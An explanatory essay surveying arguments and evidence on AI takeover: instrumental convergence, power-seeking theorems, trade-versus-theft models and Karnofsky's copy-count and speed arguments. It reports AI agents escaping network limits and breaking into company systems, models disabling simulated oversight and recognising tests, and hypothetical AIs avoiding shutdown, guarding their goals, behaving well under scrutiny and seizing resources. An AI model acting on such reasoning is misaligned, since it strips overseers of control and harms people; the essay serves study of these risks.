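# How an AI system could acquire resources and overcome human opposition: the arguments and the evidence

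## What an AI takeover would involve

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. In 1951, Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, raised the prospect of thinking machines taking control, as Jha, Svarc and Bagiński recount in *Position* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an official review by more than 100 experts, reports that some specialists find such outcomes implausible while others think even human extinction is plausible. It traces the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

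MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) summarise the argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. AI systems become able to outsmart people, and their combined thinking capacity far exceeds humanity's. Many of them pursue goals, and if those goals conflict with human interests, the systems may do better if they are in charge. A system that reasons this way could behave well under scrutiny and act later, when it is harder to stop. This argument combines many separate claims about how developers build AI and about economics, politics and war.

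### Models, weights, training and agents

A leading AI system is built around a model, a computer program that takes in text, images or other data and produces an output. Programmers build the model as a network of simple processing units, which learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules they have written out. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Bengio and colleagues describe two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous number of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, for example by rewarding outputs they want and penalising ones they do not.

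Developers cannot fully predict what behaviour this process will produce. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old location. A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend, and this AI is a harmless example. The word "goal" here describes behaviour and implies nothing about an inner life. Sienicki and Sienicki point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that a system need not be conscious or hostile to cause serious harm.

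An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, such as running code or using websites. Developers make one by connecting a model to tools and to software that lets it plan, remember and keep working with little supervision.

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, stored in computer files, together with the code that runs it. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying its weights is much like copying any other large file. Each copy works like the original, and deleting one doesn't affect the others. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while others keep them private and let customers use the model over the internet. How many copies can run at once, and how fast, is limited by compute, the computing power used to train, run and experiment on AI models.

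### Outcomes that resemble a takeover

Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, describes takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in the process. This excludes cases where a small group of people uses AI to take power over everyone else, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call human takeover. The AI in such a coup might do exactly what its operators ask, so making AI systems obedient would not protect anyone else. Human misuse could also lead to an AI takeover. A person could instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe less human control would be good, and nobody might be able to regain control of the system afterwards.

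Disempowerment means humans losing the ability to shape their future, and takeover is one route to it. Disempowerment can also happen gradually, without any seizure of control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) summarises an influential account of this by Kulveit and colleagues, in which people play a shrinking part in the economy and culture, and humanity becomes less able to keep these systems in line with its values.

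The claim that a takeover would cause human extinction needs further argument, because humans live all over the world in very different circumstances and some might adapt. Sienicki and Sienicki treat extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints, and note that people might live on in material comfort after losing all influence over civilisation's direction. The outcomes are still connected. Bales observes that many decisions today are made by people who care whether humanity survives, and a takeover would remove that safeguard.

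Governments and AI companies often use the looser term "loss of control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, workable definition of it in AI research or in other safety-critical industries, although Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers both cover it. Existing definitions vary considerably in strictness. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, applies the term when humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio and colleagues also require that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. An agent that ran unchecked for a weekend before engineers switched it off might meet the UN panel's definition but would not meet the stricter one. Meeting either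 definition does not in itself amount to takeover, since a system that nobody can stop may have little influence over humanity's future.

### Power over people and power to achieve things

Many writers on AI takeover try to show that AI systems might acquire vast power. Bales, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues that it does not follow that humans would lose power. Whether they would lose it depends on what "power" means.

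Power over someone is the ability to get them to do things they would not otherwise do. Power to achieve things is the capacity to take a broad range of actions, and money and useful technologies both add to it. When one party has illegitimate power over another, the other necessarily loses out, but gaining power to achieve things need not make anyone else worse off. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich, for example, and patients benefit too. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that power helps with almost any goal, and this reason concerns power to achieve things. Inferring directly that humans lose power when AI systems gain it therefore confuses power to achieve things with power over people.

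Bales separates three ways in which people could end up disempowered:

- **Domination:** AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Legitimacy matters here, because a sports coach has power over a team without disempowering it.
- **Incapacitation:** people lose the capacity to get food and shelter, form social ties and build good daily lives.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

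These outcomes can occur separately. If humans kept most of Earth's resources and lived well while AI systems took the rest of the galaxy and built a civilisation there, humanity would be largely disenfranchised, but nobody would be incapacitated. Of the three, disenfranchisement is closest to what most authors mean by takeover.

AI power could lead to these outcomes if a system sought power over people, whether to use their labour or to prevent them from shutting it down or building a competitor. Bales finds two weaknesses in this argument. It requires a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, in which a system is strong enough to overpower people but still has something to gain from their work or to lose from their resistance. It is also strongest if force would serve the system better than trade. Nations often trade because war harms even the winner, and an AI system that attacked humans would invite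 retaliation, perhaps with the help of whatever AI systems humans still controlled. If several powerful AI systems were competing, people could ally with some of them against others.

The other route is through resources, and it does not require a Goldilocks zone. A system that takes land, energy or materials for its own purposes may leave too little for people, even if it has no interest in them. The scope of the system's goal matters most here. A stock-trading system that must give advice on one trade within the next minute needs very few resources. One that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, could always use more resources.

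Bales ends with ten claims that bear on the case for radical disempowerment. Four concern goals: some AI systems will be goal-driven, some of their goals will be broad in scope, humans will lack the control needed to make the goals safe, and seeking power will help achieve them. Three concern the means: some of these systems will be far more capable than people at relevant tasks, they will outnumber people, and people will voluntarily give them substantial power. The last three concern circumstances: the Goldilocks zone exists, force works better than cooperation, and AI systems will gain power in ways that take it from others. The conclusion does not depend on every claim being true, and would not be certain even if all ten were. Bales thinks the case is relatively strong if the boldest assumptions hold, but considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

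The trade objection is reasonable, but it depends on humans keeping something worth trading or some ability to retaliate. A large enough gap in capability between AI systems and humans could remove both.

### The seven steps

Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will acquire power, so the ten claims contain little about how a system would survive an attempt to shut it down or keep control afterwards. Most takeover arguments cover both, at least in outline, and share a sequence of seven steps.

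1. **The AI has a goal that conflicts with human control.** The argument must show that training or instructions would produce such a goal and that the system would act on it.
2. **It gains abilities.** It must reach the particular skills that the later steps call for, which is a stronger claim than being impressive in general.
3. **It gains resources.** Compute, money, human help and physical means all have owners already, and an argument must explain why a system could come to command enough of them.
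4. **It avoids or survives being shut down.** Either the people responsible would fail to notice in time, or noticing would not be enough to stop it.
5. **It gets ahead of rivals, including other AIs.** No company, government or competing AI system could be in a position to hold it in check.
6. **It defeats organised opposition.** It must prevail against people and institutions that know what is happening and act together.
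7. **It keeps control.** Humans must be unable to win control back later, and the system must be able to maintain whatever it depends on.

The steps don't have to happen strictly in this order. Some could happen together, and people might willingly supply the resources in step 3 long before any conflict. Even if each step had an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a chance of about 21 percent. That figure is for a single route, and the total would be higher if several routes could lead to the same outcome.

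Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each link needs its own argument and that evidence for one does not automatically support the rest. A recent case, for example, is serious evidence about the early links but has almost no bearing on whether an AI could outpace every rival, beat organised opposition or stay in charge. From May to July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around the limits on their network access. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. No human directed the individual steps. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* examines these events. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it were all present in a real system. The panel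 gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

The later steps have had less attention. Bengio and colleagues say that one of the main gaps in the evidence on loss of control is a lack of detailed threat modelling, meaning accounts of how harm would come about.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can test existing AI systems for misaligned goals, dangerous abilities and resistance to shutdown. Nobody can run a full trial of steps 5 to 7, so claims about those steps depend much more on reasoning and judgement.

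An argument can show that a step follows from certain premises, but the premises need support from elsewhere. A mathematical model makes the assumptions exact and makes it possible to see which ones most affect the result, such as how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next. A scenario is a story with actors and a sequence of events. It can show that the steps are consistent with one another, but vivid detail does not make the story more likely.

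Measurements show how far an ability has come and how quickly it is growing, but projecting that growth forward assumes the trend will continue. A laboratory test can show that a system will do something under set conditions, but those conditions can make the system seem more or less dangerous than it is in practice. Bengio and colleagues describe models that disabled simulated oversight after researchers told them to achieve a goal "at all costs", an unusual instruction. They also report that leading models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in tests may not carry over to ordinary use.

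An incident shows what an AI system did under the safeguards a company had in place, but a single incident cannot establish how often such things happen. Expert studies include surveys of researchers and assessments of whether governments could stop an AI system that had escaped control. They can draw on knowledge of institutions, infrastructure and conflict that no test of a model supplies. Their findings are judgements that depend heavily on who took part and what the participants assumed the AI could do.

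## Why an AI might seek resources and resist control: arguments and theorems

The best-known argument for why an AI system might take early steps toward a takeover applies even if nobody gives the system a hostile goal. Money, compute and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a system with a harmless one might still gather resources and resist people who tried to stop it. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals would converge on the same few instrumental goals, which they pursue as means to their final goals.

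### Goals that would help with almost any aim

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro illustrated these drives with a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

A robot whose goal is to play chess has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it would then play no more chess. It has a reason to improve itself, because faster learning or more efficient software would improve every later game. It also has a reason to keep its goal unchanged, because a different goal could lead its future self to do something else. Space, time, energy and matter would all help it play more or better chess, and nothing in its goal gives weight to the people who would lose them.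 Omohundro doubted that barriers would contain such a system, because it would treat a ban on modifying itself as another problem to solve.

The argument assumes that advanced systems behave consistently, and Omohundro gave an economic reason to expect this. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever without ending up anywhere better. A system able to rewrite itself would have a reason to remove such inconsistencies, until it acted as if it were maximising a utility function, a single numerical measure of how good each outcome is. Omohundro allowed exceptions to goal preservation. In a conflict, for example, an agent might gain by acquiring a desire for revenge and letting its opponent see it, because this would make its threats credible.

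The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, and in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's list has five items: self-preservation, keeping one's goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Bostrom combines this list with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, high intelligence would not in itself make a system care about people. Bostrom used these two ideas to outline an argument for expecting catastrophe by default, but hedged it heavily, as Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence*.

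Bostrom also infers that because these things would be useful, intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Gallow rejects that inference. Being a billionaire might help with many of Gallow's aims, but Gallow is not trying to become one, because trying would take too much time and might well fail.

### A theorem about keeping options open

The informal argument leaves "almost any aim" vague. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) makes that phrase precise for a type of problem called a Markov decision process. This has a finite set of states, a set of actions and known rules for where each action leads, which can include chance. A reward function, R, gives every state a number. A policy chooses an action in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards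 count. When γ is close to 1, rewards in the distant future count almost as much as immediate ones.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, on average, across many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V(s, γ) is the maximum discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent cannot affect. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In Bales's terms, this is power to achieve things rather than power over people.

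The theorem then compares two actions by reassigning a reward function's numbers to the states in every possible way and counting how many of the reshuffled versions favour each action. Turner and colleagues say that an action tends to be optimal if, for any initial reward function, at least as many versions favour it as favour the alternative. Suppose that going right opens up a copy of every future that going left does, with the states renamed. Swapping the rewards of the matching states turns each version that makes left better into one that makes right better, so the versions favouring left can never outnumber those favouring right. If right also offers worthwhile futures beyond the copy, more versions favour right than left for at least some initial reward functions.

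A small example shows how this works. An agent stands at a junction where one action leads to shutdown, a state it can never leave. The other leads to a crossroads, from which it can reach any of three permanent end states, A, B and C. The agent maximises its average reward over the long run, so only the reward of its final state matters. Now draw the four rewards independently from one continuous distribution. Ties have zero probability and no state has an advantage, so each has a 1 in 4 chance of offering the highest reward:

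P(max(R(A), R(B), R(C)) > R(shutdown)) = 3/4

The agent therefore avoids shutdown three times in four. With 99 end states beyond the crossroads, it would do so 99 times in 100.

Counting the ways to reshuffle the rewards gives the same answer. Rewards of 10, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in 6 of them, and one of the three states beyond the crossroads gets it in the other 18. The crossroads also has more power under the power formula. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the crossroads has 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws.

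Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown, because designers often represent it as a single state with no exit. In their Pac-Man example, the maze and ghosts stay the same but random rewards replace the usual score. Most reward functions still favour staying alive, because death leads to a single "game over" state.

However, the action that gains more power is not always more likely to be optimal. In another of Turner and colleagues' environments, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first action is optimal only a third of the time. They also state that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They conjecture that optimal agents with long horizons would accumulate resources at others' expense, but they have no formal account of when power-seeking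 disempowers anyone else.

### From the theorem to trained models

In real tasks, the agent usually lacks some information, and training rarely produces an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both limits but expect their main conclusions to carry over. The assumption about rewards is harder to defend, because counting gives every reshuffling of the rewards equal weight, while developers try to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour. In the junction example, a developer who assigns the 10 to shutdown gets an agent that shuts down every time, even though 18 other arrangements favour the crossroads. Turner and colleagues also accept this, but warn that it may be hard to specify rewards that avoid bad incentives.

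In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad raised five challenges to such theorems, and returned to the subject in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). In one example, Thorstad sees an old lady crossing the street and values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values describes someone who thinks robbing her is mildly good and helping her is terrible, but this doesn't show that Thorstad could easily have become such a person. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of ways to reassign the values so that they favour crime, but it doesn't make Thorstad much more likely to commit one.

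The comparison assumes that an AI would learn values reliably enough to avoid disaster, and people worried about misalignment doubt this. But it does show that counting the possible bad goals is not a way to estimate how likely training is to produce one.

The count also depends on how one divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If nine Dreamland end states replace shutdown in the junction example, the best of the twelve end states is in Dreamland three times in four. If real agents would therefore tend to enter Dreamland, developers could easily fix the problem by adding one. But agents might instead recognise that the nine states are much alike and value them equally. The number of states would then be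 a poor guide to behaviour, and the original conclusion about shutdown would lose its support.

A defender of the theorem could reply that many goals depend on the state of the outside world, but few depend on how sheep are counted. This is plausible for goals such as curing a disease or making money. But it assumes something about what goals AI systems will have, and the theorem was appealing because it seemed to need very few such assumptions.

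Trained models may not pursue a single goal. Reinforcement learning uses rewards to adjust a model's weights, but the model need not come to aim for the reward. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider the possibility that a highly capable AI would run on competing rules of thumb, each active in certain situations. They reply that very capable systems will probably be able to plan, because planning is such a flexible way to solve problems, and that a system that can plan can recognise when power would help. They add that even without planning, training might favour rules of thumb that happen to gain power. These replies extend the concern to more kinds of system, but they do not establish how common or extreme power-seeking would be.

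### How strong the effect is

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Each possible outcome has a number for how well it satisfies Sia. No outcome has a higher expected number than any other, and knowing one number doesn't help predict the others. Sia can also care about how an outcome comes about. For instance, it might prefer to keep calculating digits of pi rather than pause to seize resources.

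In a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. With three or more options, and a stronger assumption about how the numbers are distributed, Sia is biased towards options with more predictable results. In Gallow's illustration, Sia chooses the three options with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 percent, instead of 33 percent each without the bias. With n options, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, which is 25 percent when there are three. Gallow sees no reason to think that gaining resources generally makes results more predictable, and suspects that cognitive enhancement would make them less predictable.

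The effects can be much larger when decisions come in stages. Suppose that each day Sia can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize the next day. Taking today's prize is best only if it beats every later one, so Sia will usually wait. The arithmetic is the same as in the junction example, and here Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues that agents with random desires tend to favour choices that allow more choices later.

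An agent with random desires would also tend to keep them in many simple decisions. In one of Gallow's cases, Sia can keep its desires and later choose the better of two outcomes, or adopt new desires that will lead it to a fixed outcome. Gallow shows that Sia is more likely than not to keep its desires, and that the chance is two in three if all the outcomes' values are drawn independently from the same distribution. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes this item on Bostrom's list, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

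Gallow denies that a bias towards more choices amounts to a bias towards survival. Sia might, for example, have to choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette, with a 1 in 6 chance of death. Each time it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most possible plans involve playing at least once, so a Sia that picks a plan at random and sticks to it will probably play. It is also unclear whether a world without humans would offer more choices, since other people force many decisions on us.

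Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung respond that dangerous behaviour would realistically involve a sequence of decisions, while most of Gallow's paper concerns one-off decisions. They see nothing in its brief discussion of sequences that contradicts instrumental convergence. Gallow told critics online that the place to object was how the paper spreads probabilities over desires, but asked what distribution they would use instead. A good answer would need evidence about the goals that training produces, and Gallow's paper ends by calling for that kind of research.

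### When seizing resources would beat trading for them

An AI that needed more resources could buy them. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models the choice between trade and theft as a game. In the game, a superintelligent AI gives no weight to human welfare and needs people's zinc to make paperclips. If it steals the zinc, people can accept the loss or punish the AI, which also harms them. The AI's payoff is S for unpunished theft, E for trade and −P for punished theft, where S > E > −P.

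People will punish theft if doing so costs them less than putting up with it. If the AI expects punishment it trades, and otherwise it steals. The same payoffs can also cover uncertainty. If p is the probability of punishment, theft has the higher expected payoff when:

(1 − p)S − pP > E, which means p < (S − E) / (S + P)

With S = 10, E = 6 and P = 10, the AI would steal if it put the chance of punishment below 20 percent. More profitable trade or harsher punishment would lower that threshold.

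Thompson then assumes the AI is too strong to punish. If it has rivals, people can move to one that takes less, so excessive theft reduces its future income. If people have nowhere to go but the AI is patient, it does better by taking only part of what they produce, much as a ruler collects taxes for years instead of looting once. If the AI has no long-term stake in humanity, people can refuse to produce more than they need to survive unless it pays in advance, because it cannot steal goods that do not exist yet. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that people can neither credibly punish nor escape, and that gives little weight to the future.

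Thompson also discusses a 2018 argument by the economist Joshua Gans that a paperclip-maximising AI might have to delegate gathering resources to other AIs, and might hold back because it could not control them. Thompson sets this possibility aside by assuming that the AI is strong enough to control its helpers.

Patience and advance payment, like trade in general, protect people only while they have something the AI wants. They might not if the AI could mine zinc more cheaply with its own machines. Some of Thompson's less catastrophic outcomes would still count as takeovers, including rule by an AI that taxes people like an autocrat.

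### Seeking more resources and seeking control

Thorstad argues that even if AI systems would pursue power, it matters how much they would pursue. Thorstad, for example, hopes to receive a monthly salary but also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it. Few people want to rule the world. A takeover argument therefore needs a very strong form of instrumental convergence, in which a wide range of agents would probably seek so much power that succeeding would permanently disempower humanity.

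People often defend this claim by arguing that developers will build misaligned systems, as Joe Carlsmith does in his influential argument for AI risk. But an AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned and poses no threat. The argument requires systems that give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or that value something else enough to outweigh that harm. Thorstad finds that existing examples of misalignment fall well short of this. In one, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head.

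Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It declined to give everyone tumours for research. This suggests that a model can recognise what people mean by an instruction, but a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what an agent will do while completing a task.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions whether extreme power would serve most goals better than a moderate amount. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung summarise the objection as saying that disempowering humanity has drawbacks as well as benefits, and that more specialised methods may work better. They reply that a sufficiently superior AI might find it easy to disempower humanity, and could use specialised methods while also gaining power. They also expect developers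 to have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals, which have no limit in time or space.

The scope of a goal, which Bales also emphasises, affects whether a takeover attempt is worth the risk. Suppose an AI that accepts human control would achieve a fraction q of what it could achieve with total control, and a failed takeover would leave it with nothing. If it cares only about its goal and maximises expected achievement, it will attempt a takeover only when the chance of success exceeds q. If its only task is to deliver a quart of milk, q is close to 1, so a takeover would have to be almost certain to succeed. For an AI that aims to make as much money as possible forever, q might be less than 0.01, so a small chance of success could be enough.

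*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) offers a qualified defence of instrumental convergence that also depends on how much power is available. In many situations an agent's options cannot be clearly ranked by how much power they bring, so the idea is of little use for predicting what the agent will do. It is more likely to be useful if agents have opportunities to gain absolute or near-absolute power. Whether an AI would ever have such an opportunity depends on how its abilities compare with those of everyone who might stop it.

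## Why an AI might be able to win: skill, numbers and speed

Writers who think an AI system could overcome human opposition usually point to its skill, the number of copies that could run at once, or how quickly those copies could think and how well they could work together. These arguments are about what would happen if an AI tried to take over, not whether it would try.

### Superior skill

The argument from skill starts with humans' dominance over other animals. In *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom credits this dominance to our brains rather than our muscles or teeth. He also suggests that brain power is the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. A system much more intelligent than people might then gain a similar advantage over us.

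The book lists six abilities that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control. Katja Grace summarises them in *Superintelligence 8*, a guide for an online reading group:

- **Intelligence amplification:** making itself more intelligent.
- **Strategising:** achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition.
- **Social manipulation:** winning support and influencing what people do.
- **Hacking:** taking over computers and money, or escaping human control.
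- **Technology research:** developing weapons, surveillance and space transport.
- **Economic productivity:** earning money to spend on its other aims.

Bostrom calls these cognitive superpowers, and counts an ability as one only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that could outdo any individual hacker would not qualify if the world's security experts, working together with their own tools, could keep up with it.

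An AI would not need all six abilities from the start. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a system able to increase its own intelligence has every other intellectual ability within "indirect reach", because it can develop the ones it lacks. Grace gives the example of an AI that is good at AI research and uses that skill to build its own social skills.

The claim that an AI could use one strength to gain others is most plausible when that strength is AI research. Other strengths transfer less easily. Hacking might bring in money, and money might buy expert advice, but neither would necessarily make the AI a better strategist. Even an excellent AI researcher might need experience or data that it could not get quickly, such as how heads of state behave in a crisis. The argument also depends heavily on how "superpower" is defined. An AI that was better at strategy than everyone else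 combined would very probably win, so the harder question is whether any AI would become that good.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, questions the comparison with other animals. Brains grew far more before humans appeared than afterwards, yet the earlier growth brought no similar jump in power. So he asks whether a supercomputer might be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse. Grace also suggests that humans may owe their power to being good at storing and sharing knowledge rather than to general intelligence. Her point weakens the comparison but is not very reassuring, because AI models already learn from vast amounts of human writing and can share information quickly.

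*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three senses, including the ability to do most of the mental tasks that people can do and a quantity measurable on a single scale. An AI could do most of those tasks without being far ahead of people in everything that matters for a takeover.

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's argument from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, includes the premise that the AI has both the cognitive and the physical means to bring any resource on Earth under its control. The six superpowers supply only the cognitive means. They might help an AI obtain the physical ones, but if it designed a weapon, somebody or something would still have to find the materials, build the equipment and test whether it works.

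### Strength in numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky (2022) argues that AIs could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. He assumes an AI that can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such an AI takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so its developer could use as much compute as the training took to run a huge number of copies.

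The calculation draws on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much compute advanced AI would need. It measures compute in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time

10¹⁶ ÷ (3.16 × 10⁷ seconds per year) ≈ 317 million years

The compute used in training could therefore run about 317 million copies for a year, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million. The essay's comparisons are also correct. If 65 percent of the world's 7.9 billion people are of working age, the copies would equal about 6 percent of that group of 5.1 billion. They would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to 1, and the staff of Intel or Google by more than 1,000 to 1.

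The number of copies depends on the ratio between the two inputs, so a tenfold change in either one changes the answer tenfold:

| Assumption | Training (FLOP) | Running one copy (FLOP per second) | Copies for a year | Share of working-age population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's figures | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 317 million | 6% |
| Running costs ten times more | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million | 0.6% |
| Running costs ten times less | 10³⁰ | 10¹³ | 3.2 billion | 62% |
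| Training takes ten times more | 10³¹ | 10¹⁴ | 3.2 billion | 62% |
| Training takes ten times less | 10²⁹ | 10¹⁴ | 32 million | 0.6% |
| Running costs ten times more and training takes ten times less | 10²⁹ | 10¹⁵ | 3.2 million | 0.06% |

An AI that is harder to train gives its developer more copies, because the developer must have gathered more compute to make it. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate, and that training takes ten times her central estimate of the compute available in 2036. Replacing both figures with her central estimates leaves only 3.2 million copies. Karnofsky says that using Cotra's central estimates throughout would give a higher total, because her central estimate of the compute needed for training is much higher. The AI would also arrive later.

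A count of copies understates how much work they could do. A year has about 8,766 hours, and a full-time employee might work 1,750 of them, so a copy running constantly would work about five times as many hours. At that rate, 317 million copies would work as many hours as 1.6 billion employees. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) also multiplies by five for this reason. It estimates that an AI company could run 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030 if AI systems used computing power as efficiently as the human brain.

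A reader of the essay pointed out that a developer that rents its computers could spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left to run copies of the system. Karnofsky replied that a system this valuable would probably attract at least as much money again, and that falling costs would soon let someone afford both training and running copies. This is plausible, but raising the money could take time, and investors and governments would learn what the system could do.

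Karnofsky treats several hundred million copies as only a starting point. They could earn money to rent more computers, and could also find ways to run more copies on each one, which could lead to explosive growth.

Numbers are only a rough measure of power. Hiring ten thousand more lawyers would not make a court hear a case sooner, and the world's most populous countries do not control the rest. The comparison with the human workforce also leaves out any AIs working for people. If a developer's rivals ran as many copies of their own AIs, and those copies remained under human control, the AIs attempting a takeover would not outnumber their opponents.

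### Speed and coordination

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which Grace summarises in *Superintelligence 5*. A system could think much faster than people, think better than they do, or combine many minds into a more capable whole. Each form could help to produce the others.

Davidson and colleagues expect that advanced AI could do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day, which would make it roughly 30 to 365 times as fast as a person. If a government took a week to decide how to respond to an AI that thought 30 times as fast as a person, the AI would have the equivalent of seven months to prepare.

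However, running copies faster would leave less compute for running more of them. Making a copy 30 times faster takes roughly 30 times as much compute, so the compute for the 317 million copies would run only about 10.6 million at that speed. The total amount of thinking would be the same. Speed would help most when each step depends on the one before, as in planning or responding to an opponent.

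Thinking faster does not make concrete set faster or people answer their email sooner. If a fraction w of a project's time goes on such delays and the AI does everything else k times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

An AI that worked 30 times as fast as humans would finish a project only about 1.9 times as fast if half of the humans' time on it went to delays that the AI couldn't shorten. If those delays took up a tenth of the time, it would finish about 7.7 times as fast. Speed would therefore help an AI much more in hacking or financial trading, which involve less waiting, than in building factories.

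Copies of an AI might also cooperate more easily than people. A human conspirator has to recruit others, any of whom could refuse or tell someone. Copies of one AI start with the same weights, so if one is willing to join a takeover, many others may be too. Different AIs might also cooperate. In a reply to readers, Karnofsky wrote that there was at least a reasonably high chance that AIs developed in similar ways would share many goals, or would find it easier to coordinate with one another than with humans.

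Copies of an AI with the same weights may still have different interests. If each copy's goal is to finish its own task, two copies may compete for the same computer. A reader of Karnofsky's essay argued that even a small difference in goals could end cooperation between AIs that pursue those goals to extremes. Copies may also share weaknesses, so a test that exposes a weakness in one copy could expose it in all of them.

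### Bodies, warning signs and friendly AIs

Karnofsky argues that even without bodies, AIs could earn money, persuade people to help them and operate robots or military equipment remotely. He compares them to a vast and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

This is a good answer for the early stages of a takeover, since people do a great deal of harm online. It is less convincing for the later stages, because computers need electricity, repairs and eventually replacements, which people currently provide. Until robots could do that work, an AI would have to keep enough people on its side or under its control. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that running a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour and could eventually cost less than $1, but they say that matching people at all physical tasks would take significant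 technical progress.

People could also switch the computers off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder. He still expects a large population of AIs to find some way to protect itself, though he calls discussion of how it would do so "necessarily speculative". Restricting the number of AIs might not help. Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, argues that if few were running and plenty of compute was for sale, one that escaped could multiply with little competition.

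Another objection is that people would notice what was happening and act in time. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but points out that civil wars and revolutions have them too, and that people can start fighting very suddenly once they see a chance of winning. Until the AIs saw such a chance, most of them would behave well, and people would treat the occasional incident as a fault rather than a reason to stop using AI.

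People kept using AI after the incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face in 2026, which fits that prediction. But the comparison with revolutions also applies to human resistance. Another comment on the essay notes that people could suddenly start fighting back, and nearly everyone would have a reason to join in.

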